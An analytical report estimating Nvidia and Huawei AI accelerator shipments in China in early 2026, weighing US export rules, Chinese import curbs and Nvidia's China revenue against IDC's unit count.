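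If all of Nvidia's 2.2 million units in 2025 were H20s and all of Huawei's 812,000 were 910Bs, the same arithmetic gives 326 exaflops for Nvidia and 317 for Huawei. These totals are nearly equal, and Bernstein's revised estimate also has the two companies tied, but this may be a coincidence because there is no sign that Bernstein measures computing power.

Comparing the chips by peak arithmetic speed favours Huawei. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second from its memory and the 910C about 3.2, according to the companies. The total memory speed of 678,000 H20s would therefore be almost 50% higher than that of 572,000 910Cs, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for generating answers. Neither measure accounts for software, which determines how much of a chip's peak speed a developer can use.

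How Huawei's newer Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's also depends on the measure. ABC News reports that analysts consider the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. According to Converge Digest, Huawei's roadmap included a planned cluster of some 520,000 of these chips that would deliver 524 exaflops on 8-bit numbers. That is about 1,000 trillion operations a second per chip, more than three times the H20's speed but about half the H200's.

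Nvidia would probably rank first by value. Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, according to the Financial Times report. If half of it came in the first six months, its revenue for the period would be $6 billion, or about $10,500 a unit. Nvidia's units would need to average about $8,900 to match that total. If they were all H20s, at the early-2024 price of $12,000 to $15,000, they would be worth $8 billion to $10 billion. Nvidia would then lead Huawei by 19% in units and by 36% to 70% in value, while Huawei would have more than twice the computing power.

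The value comparison is the roughest of the three because prices changed during the year. 虎嗅网 reports that the 950PR's price rose from around 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, mostly because memory became more expensive. Huawei's sales were also rising, so less than half of its annual revenue may have come in the first six months.

Any lead Huawei has in computing power is limited to China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia worldwide in 2026.

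## Which Nvidia chips could legally reach China

IDC's product list is not public, so the next best way to estimate the mix of chips in the 678,000 units is to look at which chips the US government allowed Nvidia to export to China in the first half of 2026, and which of those the Chinese government allowed in.

### US rules from April 2025 to January 2026

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, as Nvidia (2025) announced with its results for that quarter. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. The October 2023 rules had restricted chips by arithmetic speed, which was low in the H20, rather than by memory speed, which was high. Reuters later put the new memory limit at 1,400 gigabytes a second, about a third of the H20's speed.

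For three months the licence requirement worked as a ban. In July Nvidia said it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had promised to grant the licences. It also announced an RTX PRO graphics card for China that it called "fully compliant". The first H20 licences followed in August, for certain customers only. US officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue, but they never published a regulation requiring this. Nvidia earned only about $60 million under these licences, equivalent to 4,000 to 5,000 H20s at $12,000 to $15,000 each.

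On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The formal rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, and has been in force since 15 January 2026. Until then the bureau had reviewed license applications for these exports under a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. It now decides case by case for some chips.

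A chip qualifies only if its total processing performance is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits. It performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of roughly 15,800 (990 times 16), and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second.

The exporter must also meet a list of conditions:

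- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- US customers will not wait longer for their orders because of the exports, and the exports will not take factory capacity from chips meant for them.
- Total shipments to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of the units shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that barred parties can't use the chips remotely.
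- An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so an H200 bound for China must first enter the United States, incur a 25% tariff and pass the inspection before it is exported. An application to ship it directly from Taiwan to China would still face a presumption of denial. ArentFox Schiff warned clients that even gathering the information for an application would be costly. The bureau expected only about 100 more applications a year.

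On a plain reading, the H20 can't qualify for the easier review under the 50% condition, because Nvidia made the chip for China and has no American shipments of it to count. The condition also limits H200 shipments to China. For all 678,000 units in IDC's count to be licensed H200s, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.36 million H200s to users in the United States.

When the rule came out, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). That benefit depended on Chinese companies being able to buy the chip.

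### Chinese orders and approvals

The Chinese government has published very little about its side of the trade. Most of what is known comes from companies and unnamed officials, so the Chinese dates below are less certain than the American ones, and the exact scope of each order is even less certain.

On 31 July 2025, while Nvidia was waiting for its H20 licences, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a back door. On 15 September China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by selling them the weaker chips that US law required. That same week the Cyberspace Administration told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia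 Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The instruction wasn't public, and Bloomberg relied on people familiar with it.

China responded similarly to the H200 at first. investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026) reported in January that China had signalled it would allow purchases only in "special circumstances". On the day the bureau posted the rule, Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) noted that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the chip. ABC News reports that Beijing had turned to promoting domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to the sales.

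According to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, the Chinese government told the country's largest AI companies to stop acquiring Nvidia processors, including the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. In May 2026, the restrictions apparently extended to a gaming product. Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China* reports that customs told logistics companies and card makers that the GeForce RTX 5090 D v2 would not receive import approval. The import block applied only to that model.

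The last of these reports is disputed. Colorful, a large Chinese maker of graphics cards, said at a trade fair in early June that no such decision existed and that it was still making and selling the card (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). Colorful had a commercial incentive to reassure buyers. It could also have been using up graphics chips imported before May, in which case both accounts could be true.

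### When the first H200s arrived

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200, but none had received any chips. On 20 May Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had "yet to generate any revenue" from the licences and didn't know whether China would let the chips in.

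Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that H200 shipments had begun but that the number was "very few", according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that Kessler called the quantity shipped to the mainland and Hong Kong "trivial", and describes these as the first deliveries since the US approved the sales. The first licensed H200s therefore most likely shipped between 20 May and 14 July. IDC's half-year ended on 30 June, within that window.

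Kessler is a good source on this because his office issues the licences. He also said he had given Congress a confidential list of the applications and their status, so members could check his account. He had reason to stress how few chips had shipped, since members of both parties were criticising him for being too lenient with China. But the trade press also reported few shipments. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even as more buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, obtained licences.

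Larger batches followed in the summer. On 18 August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks", according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). A few other Chinese companies expected similar shipments. The timing suggests the chips arrived in July or August, too late for IDC's count.

Nvidia's accounts put an upper limit on licensed H200 shipments. The share of revenue that Kress gave on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) implies licensed H200 sales of under $890 million in the quarter to 26 July. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers around $27,000 for an H200. At that price, Nvidia shipped fewer than 33,000 in the quarter. Even if all of them left before the end of June, they would be less than 5% of the 678,000 units.

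The two batches of 10,000 chips are within this limit. At $27,000 per chip, they would have brought in $540 million, or 0.6% of Data Center revenue, if Nvidia booked all of them by 26 July.

The licences allowed far more H200s than Nvidia is reported to have delivered. The US had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 each, according to the Financial Times, and by mid-August the two had received about a tenth of their allowance. If all of the roughly ten companies cleared by May had the same ceiling, Nvidia had permission to ship about a million H200s, compared with reported deliveries of some 20,000. Reuters reported in December 2025, before the terms were known, that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, so demand wasn't the obstacle either.

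Chinese policy held the numbers down. To protect domestic chipmakers, the Chinese government wants companies to keep most of these chips outside the mainland, and regulators have told them they can ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes mainland imports as subject to individual approval. A US licence for China also covers Hong Kong, because US export law treats it as part of China, but a Chinese company that wanted its H200s in Malaysia would face the presumption of denial. Market trackers usually treat Hong Kong as a separate market, so H200s kept there might never appear in IDC's China figures.

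### What IDC would count

东方财富网 describes IDC's figures as covering China's data-center AI chip market, which doesn't make clear whether they include graphics cards used in data centers. If the China report follows IDC's worldwide server tracker, it probably counts cards that vendors ship inside servers but not cards that companies buy separately.

The table lists the main products Nvidia could have supplied and their status during the first half of 2026. Memory speeds and capacities come from Nvidia's published specifications, except those for the RTX PRO 6000D, which come from press reports. L20 and L2 prices vary by reseller.

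| Product | Memory | Memory speed (GB/s) | Price | US status | Chinese status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 GB | 4,000 | $12,000–15,000 (early 2024) | Licence needed | Large companies told to stop buying |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 | About $27,000 | Licence needed, case-by-case review | No known import before late May |
| RTX PRO 6000D | GDDR7 type | 1,100–1,398 | About 50,000 yuan ($7,000) | No licence needed | Large companies told to cancel orders |
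| L20 | 48 GB | 864 | No list price | No licence needed | No reported order against it |
| L2 | 24 GB | 300 | No list price | No licence needed | No reported order against it |
| GeForce RTX 5090 D | 32 GB | 1,792 | 16,499 yuan ($2,300) at launch | Over the memory limit of April 2025 | No reported order against it |
| GeForce RTX 5090 D v2 | 24 GB | 1,344 | 16,499 yuan ($2,300) at launch | No licence needed | Reported import block from May, disputed |
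| B200 and B300 | 180 GB or more | About 8,000 | $30,000 or more | Presumption of denial | Not relevant without a US licence |

### The H20 from old stock

IDC would certainly class the H20 as a data-center accelerator, since Nvidia sells it for nothing else. But it is hard to find enough of them, because new H20s needed a US licence throughout the half, Nvidia had shipped only a few thousand under licence by early 2026, and the Chinese government was telling the largest buyers to avoid them.

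That leaves chips that entered China before 9 April 2025. The licence requirement covers exports, so a distributor in Shenzhen who already owned H20s could keep selling them, and a server maker could install them a year later. Some of this surely happened. But 678,000 H20s would have been $8 billion to $10 billion of stock left unused from April to at least January, while Chinese buyers were complaining that they couldn't get enough accelerators. Leftover H20s could plausibly account for tens of thousands of units, perhaps more, but hardly for most of the count.

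The same problem arises with the H20 in late 2025. IDC's figures imply about 990,000 Nvidia units, but only a few thousand were licensed H20s. Unless the rest was older stock, much of Nvidia's total already consisted of other products, either licence-free or unofficial.

### The RTX PRO 6000D

Nvidia designed this card to avoid the April 2025 requirement. It uses GDDR7, the memory used in gaming cards, instead of the H20's much faster stacked memory. Before the card's release, Tom's Hardware (2025) gave its bandwidth as 1,100 gigabytes a second. Reuters gave 1,398, which would put it just under the reported limit of 1,400. Both figures are about a third of the H20's bandwidth or less, so the card generates text more slowly than an H20 when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. TechRadar's *Nvidia will sell a special version of its most powerful GPU* predicted that Chinese cloud companies would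 make up for this by running many cards in parallel.

Tom's Hardware treated the RTX 6000D and the RTX PRO 6000D as two separate products, but later reports seem to use both names for a single card.

Tom's Hardware, citing DigiTimes, wrote that Nvidia aimed to ship one to two million RTX6000D units by the end of 2025 and recover more than $10 billion of lost sales. That works out at $5,000 to $10,000 a card, which agrees with the price of around 50,000 yuan in The Standard's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms*. IDC's 678,000 units would be between a third and two-thirds of that planned total, so the RTX6000D is the only licence-free product with reported volumes comparable to IDC's figure.

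Demand was apparently much smaller. Two people with knowledge of the purchasing talks said buyers found the card expensive for what it did, according to The Standard. In tests it was slower than the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card that the US bans from China but grey-market sellers offered at less than half the price. Some large companies placed no orders. Bloomberg reported that several others had indicated they would buy tens of thousands of cards before the Cyberspace Administration told them to cancel.

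Neither report rules out sales to smaller companies, universities or local governments' computing centers in 2026. The order reached Alibaba and other large companies, but it is unclear which smaller organizations, if any, also received it. If Nvidia had already built hundreds of thousands of these cards, it and its distributors had a strong reason to sell them to any willing buyer. But there are no published delivery figures, and a production target from July 2025 is weak evidence of what shipped a year later.

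IDC would probably count the card. Bloomberg calls it a workstation chip that companies can repurpose for AI, but the buyers Bloomberg names run data centers.

### L20, L2 and workstation cards

Nvidia introduced the L20 and L2 server cards along with the H20 after the October 2023 rules, and designed them to fit the limits just as closely. At that time, a data-center chip needed a licence if its total processing performance was at least 1,600 and its performance density, which is that total divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 3.2. The L20 performs 239 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total of 1,912. Its area is about 609 square millimetres, so its density is 3.14. The L2 has a much higher density, but its total is 1,544. Both cards have memory much slower than 1,400 gigabytes a second, so the April 2025 requirement didn't affect them.

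The L20 is little known, but it performs about 120 trillion 16-bit operations a second, four-fifths of the H20's speed. Its memory is about a fifth as fast. It suits image recognition, recommendation systems and smaller language models. The L2 is weaker and draws so little power that it fits in ordinary servers. IDC would count both, since Nvidia sells them for servers.

No report gives 2026 order or delivery figures for either card. Both belong to a generation that Nvidia launched in 2022, so the company may have been winding down production.

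Nvidia has also sold several workstation cards that fall below the US limits, including the RTX 5000 Ada and the RTX 5880 Ada, a version for China with up to 48 gigabytes of memory. TweakTown's *US government might not like NVIDIA's new RTX 5880 Ada workstation GPU* noted that the RTX 5000 Ada was outside the updated rules. In the spring of 2026, Nvidia said it could still ship uncontrolled products to China, such as gaming and workstation GPUs, even though it considered itself shut out of the data-center market there. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) names compliant cards and overseas rentals as China's two routes to Nvidia computing power, which suggests that more than a handful of compliant cards were arriving.

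It is less clear whether IDC counts workstation cards. A data-center count shouldn't include a card in an engineer's desktop, but it could include the same model in a server.

### The GeForce RTX 5090 D

Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, is too fast to sell in China under US rules, so the company sells a slower version there. The original version, the RTX 5090 D, was rated at 2,375 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, or half that without a shortcut for skipping zeros. US rules multiply the lower speed by the number of bits, which gives a score of 4,750, just below the limit of 4,800. But the card's memory was faster than the April 2025 requirement allowed. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced it with the RTX 5090 D v2, which has a quarter less memory and runs it a quarter slower, at 1,344 gigabytes a second.

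The v2 is cheap, and engineers can put it in servers. The Next Web writes that companies could install it "at scale for training and inference workloads" without breaching the export controls. This may be why Chinese customs took an interest in a gaming card. Nvidia's software terms forbid the use of GeForce cards in data centers, so large server makers tend not to offer servers with them, but smaller Chinese builders have long done so.

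Nvidia could lawfully ship the card throughout the first half of 2026, and any Chinese block would have affected only the last weeks. But most buyers were presumably gamers, and the cards that went into data centers often arrived loose. IDC probably counted only a small part of those, if any. No one has published figures for cards sold to data centers.

### The B200 and B300

The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 36,000, well above the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review. Its memory is also too fast, and the B300 exceeds both limits too. Under the January rule, the presumption of denial still applies to every application for such chips, and there is no report that the Commerce Department has granted one for a customer in China. Neither chip could legally reach the country. If IDC counted any, they came through unofficial supply.

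US rules restrict chips by speed rather than by generation, so statements that "Blackwell" is barred from China can mislead. Blackwell is a generation of Nvidia designs that includes the RTX PRO 6000D and the RTX 5090 D v2 as well as the B200. A Chinese distributor could therefore truthfully report shipping Blackwell products without having handled a B200.

The same restriction applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May, the Commerce Department issued guidance about a possible loophole through which some had obtained Blackwell chips. Kessler told Congress that companies without a licence for these chips should report themselves. In any case, IDC's China count shouldn't include chips in data centers in other countries.

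### Sorting the candidates

Legal permission to sell a chip in China does not show how many Nvidia shipped. The H200 is the clearest case, as licences covered perhaps a million chips but almost none had been delivered by the end of June. The RTX PRO 6000D needed no US licence, and nobody outside Nvidia and its distributors seems to know whether ten thousand or half a million reached buyers.

If most of the 678,000 units were supplied lawfully, then most were licence-free cards that cost a few thousand dollars each, and some were older H20s. That mix would put Nvidia far behind Huawei in computing power. For example, 678,000 L20s would supply about 81 exaflops, while Huawei's shipments would supply at least 223 if they were all Ascend 910Bs. If IDC instead counted mainly large data-center chips, lawful supply can't explain the total.

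The marks below are judgements about whether each product, through lawful supply alone, contributed at least 10,000 units to IDC's count.

| Candidate | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| L20, L2 and compliant workstation cards | Likely | They needed no US licence, no reported Chinese order names them, and IDC would count those in servers. Their numbers are unknown. |
| RTX PRO 6000D | Possible | It needed no US licence and Nvidia reportedly planned over a million, but the Chinese regulator told large buyers to cancel. |
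| H20 | Possible | Stock from before April 2025 could still ship. New licensed sales were tiny. |
| GeForce RTX 5090 D v2 | Possible | It was lawful and cheap, but IDC would probably count only cards that vendors shipped in servers. |
| GeForce RTX 5090 D | Unlikely | Its memory exceeded the April 2025 limit, and Nvidia had replaced it. |
| H200 | Unlikely | Deliveries began after 20 May, and a US official still called them trivial on 14 July. |
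| B200 and B300 | Unlikely | They exceeded both limits for case-by-case review, and no licence is known. |

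## What Nvidia's accounts show about China revenue

If Nvidia lawfully sold hundreds of thousands of accelerators for the Chinese market in early 2026, its accounts should show the revenue. Its revenue from China was $12.4 billion in the six months to 26 July 2026, 9% less than a year earlier. Its sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and the H200, fell by more than 80%. The 44% fall in IDC's unit count lies between these two declines, but neither revenue figure covers the same products as IDC's count.

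### Nvidia's quarters and IDC's half-year

Nvidia's fiscal year 2027 began on 26 January 2026, and its first two quarters ended on 26 April and 26 July. Data Center revenue, which includes networking equipment as well as processors, was $75.2 billion in the first quarter and $89.0 billion in the second. The two quarters start 25 days after IDC's half-year starts and end 26 days after it ends.

The mismatch is small. H200 deliveries were just starting in July, so Nvidia's figures probably include some chips that shipped too late for IDC's count. The January days missing from Nvidia's figures fall in a quarter when it sold almost no Hopper chips to China. If anything, the figures for the two quarters overstate Hopper sales in IDC's period.

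### What counts as China revenue

| Quarter ended | Total revenue | China revenue | China's part of the total | Hopper sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $9.66 billion | 22% | $4.6 billion |
| 27 July 2025 | $46.7 billion | $3.99 billion | 9% | None |
| 26 October 2025 and 25 January 2026, together | $125.1 billion | $6.03 billion | 5% | About $60 million |
| 26 April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $4.55 billion | 6% | None |
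| 26 July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $7.88 billion | 8% | Under $0.89 billion |

The figures for 2026 and their year-earlier comparisons come from Nvidia's filings for its April and July quarters. The third row uses Nvidia's annual accounts, which show China revenue of $19.7 billion in the year to 25 January 2026. Subtracting the first two quarters leaves $6.0 billion for the last two, an average of about $3.0 billion each.

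Since the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia has assigned revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters. It previously used the billing address, so a Chinese company's purchases could be counted under Singapore or elsewhere if its invoices went to an office there. Nvidia recalculated earlier periods when it changed the method, which raised China revenue for the quarter to April 2025 from $5.5 billion to $9.7 billion. China revenue for the quarter to April 2026 was $4.55 billion, down 53% from the recalculated figure. Comparing it with the original $5.5 billion understates the fall at 18%.

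The China revenue line includes gaming chips, workstation cards, networking equipment and chips for cars, and Nvidia doesn't publish a breakdown. The line also doesn't show where products end up. The graphics-card maker Colorful has its headquarters in Shenzhen, so a gaming chip it buys from Nvidia counts as China revenue even if the finished card is sold in Germany. Lenovo, which makes PCs and servers and has main offices in Beijing and Hong Kong, sells worldwide. If Nvidia classes Lenovo as Chinese, the line also includes chips for servers in Europe and America.

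China revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the April and July quarters of 2026. Licensed H200s can account for at most $0.89 billion of that increase. Edge Computing, Nvidia's name for its business outside data centers, grew by $0.83 billion worldwide. Even if both amounts came entirely from Chinese companies, $1.6 billion of the increase would be unexplained. Most of that probably came from Data Center products other than Hopper chips, such as networking equipment, licence-free server cards or systems for use abroad. Part of it could also have come from gaming-chip orders shifting from Taiwanese card makers to Chinese ones.

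### H20 and H200 sales since early 2025

In the quarter to April 2025 Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, nearly all of them before the licence requirement of 9 April. It then took a $4.5 billion charge, announced in May 2025, for H20 stock and for components it had already agreed to buy. It could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s in the April quarter, and it expected the requirement to reduce H20 sales by about $8.0 billion in the following quarter.

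Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China in the quarter to July 2025. It sold about $650 million of them to one customer outside China, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge, according to the results Nvidia (2025) published that August. Some Chinese customers had received licences by then, but Kress said on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company hadn't shipped any H20s under them.

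Sales barely picked up after that. By the end of October 2025, Nvidia had earned about $50 million from the licensed H20s, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025). Kress told investors in November that "sizable purchase orders never materialized", which she blamed on geopolitics and growing competition in China (Climateer Invest, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). In its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia put the total at about $60 million.

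In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200s and purchase commitments, before it had shipped more than a fraction of the H200s its licences allowed. On the August 2026 call, Kress said that Nvidia's H200 shipments to Chinese customers had come to "less than 1% of our total data center revenue". This figure covers only the second quarter, which ended on 26 July. In its quarterly filing, Nvidia used almost the same words about all Data Center Hopper products.

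Nvidia's filing for the previous quarter records no shipments of Hopper products to China. The maximum for the two quarters combined is therefore 1% of $89.0 billion, or $0.89 billion.

Both statements cover only Hopper chips. The RTX PRO 6000D belongs to the Blackwell generation and the L20 to the older Ada Lovelace generation, so the statements don't rule out sales of either card in China, in any quantity.

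### Revenue per unit

That ceiling is the basis of the earlier figure of about $1,300 for each of IDC's 678,000 units. Applying the 1% ceiling to both quarters, which is wrong for the April quarter, would give $1.64 billion, or about $2,400 a unit. Both per-unit figures are far below the price of an H200, about $27,000, or an H20, at least $12,000. Even $1.64 billion would have bought only about 61,000 H200s, 9% of IDC's count, and under the correct ceiling the share is less than 5%.

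At those prices, Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in those six months made up at most 5% of the units. The rest could be licence-free cards, chips that Nvidia sold earlier, or chips that it sold to buyers in other countries.

The table reverses the test by multiplying the 678,000 units by the price of each product they might have contained and comparing the results with Nvidia's China revenue for the half-year. It uses the prices given earlier, including $30,000 for a B200.

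| Products in the 678,000 units | Value | As a percentage of China revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All H200 | $18.3 billion | 147% |
| 90% H20, 10% B200 | $9.4–11.2 billion | 75–90% |
| All H20 | $8.1–10.2 billion | 65–82% |
| 70% RTX PRO 6000D, 20% H20, 10% B200 | $7.0–7.4 billion | 56–59% |
| All RTX PRO 6000D | $4.7 billion | 38% |
| Half RTX PRO 6000D, half GeForce RTX 5090 D v2 | $3.2 billion | 25% |

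These values are rough. The H20 price is from early 2024, and the GeForce price is the retail price at launch. Nvidia would receive less than the retail price because it mostly sells the chip to card makers.

The China revenue total rules out only the first mix, which would cost more than that total. Nvidia's statements about Hopper also rule out any mix in which the company sold large numbers of H20s to China during the half. Nvidia couldn't lawfully sell the B200 there, so only the last two rows consist of products that it could have sold to Chinese customers in bulk in early 2026. Those mixes would require $3 billion to $5 billion, leaving at least $6.8 billion of China revenue for gaming chips, networking and everything else, even with H200 sales at their ceiling. This split is plausible, but nothing in the accounts confirms it.

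Nvidia would also have earned revenue from chips that reached China through unofficial supply, normally recorded under the first buyer's country. If a tenth of IDC's units were B200s, they would have cost about $2.0 billion, or 1.2% of Nvidia's Data Center revenue for the half-year, which is too little to stand out.

### The same test for 2025

The gap between IDC's unit figures and Nvidia's Hopper sales already existed in 2025 and was widest in the second half of that year. Each column in the table pairs an IDC half-year with two Nvidia quarters, the second of which ends about four weeks after the half-year.

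| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia units in IDC's count | about 1.21 million | about 0.99 million | 678,000 |
| Hopper sales to China | $4.6 billion | about $60 million | under $0.89 billion |
| Hopper sales per unit | $3,800 | $60 | under $1,300 |
| All China revenue | $13.6 billion | $6.0 billion | $12.4 billion |
| All China revenue per unit | $11,300 | $6,100 | $18,300 |

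At $12,000 to $15,000 each, $4.6 billion of H20s is 307,000 to 383,000 chips, about a quarter to a third of the units in the first half of 2025. Delays between sale and delivery can explain much of the rest, because Nvidia sold the H20 freely until April. If Nvidia sold $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter to January 2025, the amount it shipped or would have shipped in the following quarter, and all of those chips reached their final buyers after New Year, they would add 470,000 to 590,000 units. That would still leave 235,000 to 430,000 units without a matching H20 sale.

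Delays can't explain the gap in the second half of 2025, when licensed H20 sales came to about $60 for each unit IDC counted. Sales of cheaper cards don't easily explain it either. At $7,000 each, 0.99 million RTX PRO 6000Ds would have cost $6.9 billion, which is more than Nvidia's revenue from China-based direct customers for all products in those six months. Either the average unit cost less than $7,000, or a large part of the supply came from old stock or through companies based outside China.

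These figures also show that IDC's 44% decline compares a half-year with billions of dollars of H20 sales to one with none. If H20s made up 780,000 to 975,000 of the units in early 2025, as in the example with delayed deliveries, Nvidia's other products made up only 235,000 to 430,000. A year later, at least 645,000 units were something other than newly licensed H200s. Unless many of those were leftover H20s, the supply of Nvidia's other products in China grew by at least half while the total fell. This is only a possibility, because the example relies on an assumed figure for late 2024.

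### Where lawful sales could be

Some of the chips probably reached China in servers built by Taiwanese companies, whose purchases Nvidia books under Taiwan. Nvidia recorded $42.3 billion of revenue from Taiwan-based customers in fiscal 2026. It didn't attribute 24% of its Data Center sales to these customers to end customers in the United States and Europe. That share was at most $10.2 billion for the year, and it included sales to end customers in Japan, Southeast Asia and Taiwan. A full year of RTX PRO 6000D sales at the early 2026 pace of 678,000 per half-year would come to $9.5 billion. Taiwanese server makers could plausibly account for part of IDC's count, but hardly all of it.

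This route doesn't help with the H20 or the H200, because a Taiwanese company, like Nvidia, needs a US licence to send either chip to China.

Nvidia may also book some of the cards outside its Data Center business, in Edge Computing, which includes workstations. Edge Computing revenue rose by $3.0 billion, or 28%, from a year earlier to $13.6 billion in the half-year to July 2026. Nvidia attributed the growth to sales of Blackwell workstations. If every unit in IDC's count had been an RTX PRO 6000D and Nvidia had booked them all in Edge Computing, they would have brought in $4.7 billion. That is 35% of the business's worldwide revenue and more than its entire growth. A few hundred thousand cards would be much more consistent with the reported growth.

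Nvidia evidently books some graphics products as Data Center revenue, perhaps when they go into servers, so a card's product family doesn't determine where its sales are counted. The company also divides its total revenue into two segments, Graphics and Compute & Networking. In the July quarter of 2026, Data Center revenue was $0.7 billion larger than Compute & Networking revenue, so at least that much must have come from the Graphics segment, which includes the RTX cards. A year earlier, Data Center revenue was the smaller of the two, so the amount coming from Graphics seems to have grown.

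In each outlook for the quarters of fiscal 2027, Nvidia assumed no Data Center compute revenue from China. Most likely, it either sold few licence-free server cards there or booked most of them as workstation products. If it had expected to sell hundreds of thousands of RTX PRO 6000Ds there as data-center products, it would probably have included the revenue, since half of IDC's count at $7,000 a card is $2.4 billion a quarter. The outlooks don't rule out such sales, though. Nvidia made the same assumption for the July quarter and then shipped some H200s to China. Its total revenue also beat the outlook by $3.6 billion in the April quarter and $5.2 billion in the July quarter, so a few billion dollars of unplanned sales wouldn't have stood out.

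Allowing for the delay between Nvidia's sales and IDC's count widens the 2026 gap. If the delay averages two months, IDC's half-year corresponds to Nvidia's sales from November 2025 to April 2026. In roughly those months, Nvidia sold about $10 million of Hopper chips to China, the difference between its totals of $50 million in the autumn and $60 million in February. That is about $15 for each of the 678,000 units.

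Old stock can explain the count only if the delay is much longer. The stock would also have to be chips that distributors, server makers or Chinese cloud companies had already bought. It can't be the H20s that Nvidia wrote off in April 2025, because Nvidia would have recorded revenue when it sold them.

Nvidia's revenue puts a rough limit on how many H20s could have been left over from earlier sales. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped 2.88 million units in China from January 2025 to June 2026. H20 sales since late January 2025 can account for at most about 390,000 of them, which leaves 2.49 million. Nvidia's China revenue from all products in the year to January 2025 was $25.0 billion. If all of it had come from H20s at $12,000 each, that would have been 2.09 million chips, and Chinese companies certainly installed many of those during 2024. H20s sold through Taiwanese server makers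 would add to that total. Even so, leftover H20s are very unlikely to explain IDC's counts for the whole eighteen months, although they could explain part of the count for early 2026.

### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Some of Nvidia's China revenue comes from equipment that never enters the country, such as chips that a Chinese company buys directly for a data center in Malaysia. If the same company rents computing power from a Malaysian cloud provider instead, neither Nvidia's China revenue nor IDC's count includes the provider's chips.

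| Transaction | Nvidia's revenue line | IDC's China count |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese cloud company buys from Nvidia for a site in China | China | Included |
| A Chinese cloud company buys from Nvidia for a site in Malaysia | China | Not included |
| A Taiwanese server maker buys from Nvidia and sells to a site in China | Taiwan | Included |
| A Malaysian cloud provider buys from Nvidia and rents to a Chinese company | Other | Not included |

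Nvidia's China revenue nearly doubled between the July quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the number of accelerators shipped in China fell. Chinese companies' direct purchases for their foreign sites may explain some of the growth, but Nvidia shouldn't have sold many accelerators this way, because restricted chips for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary also need a US licence. Networking equipment and gaming chips, which are less restricted, may account for more of the growth.

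However, foreign data centers can't explain the 678,000 units, which have very little revenue clearly tied to them. Equipment in those data centers adds revenue without adding units in China. If part of the $12.4 billion was for equipment abroad, less of it could have paid for the accelerators that IDC counted in China.

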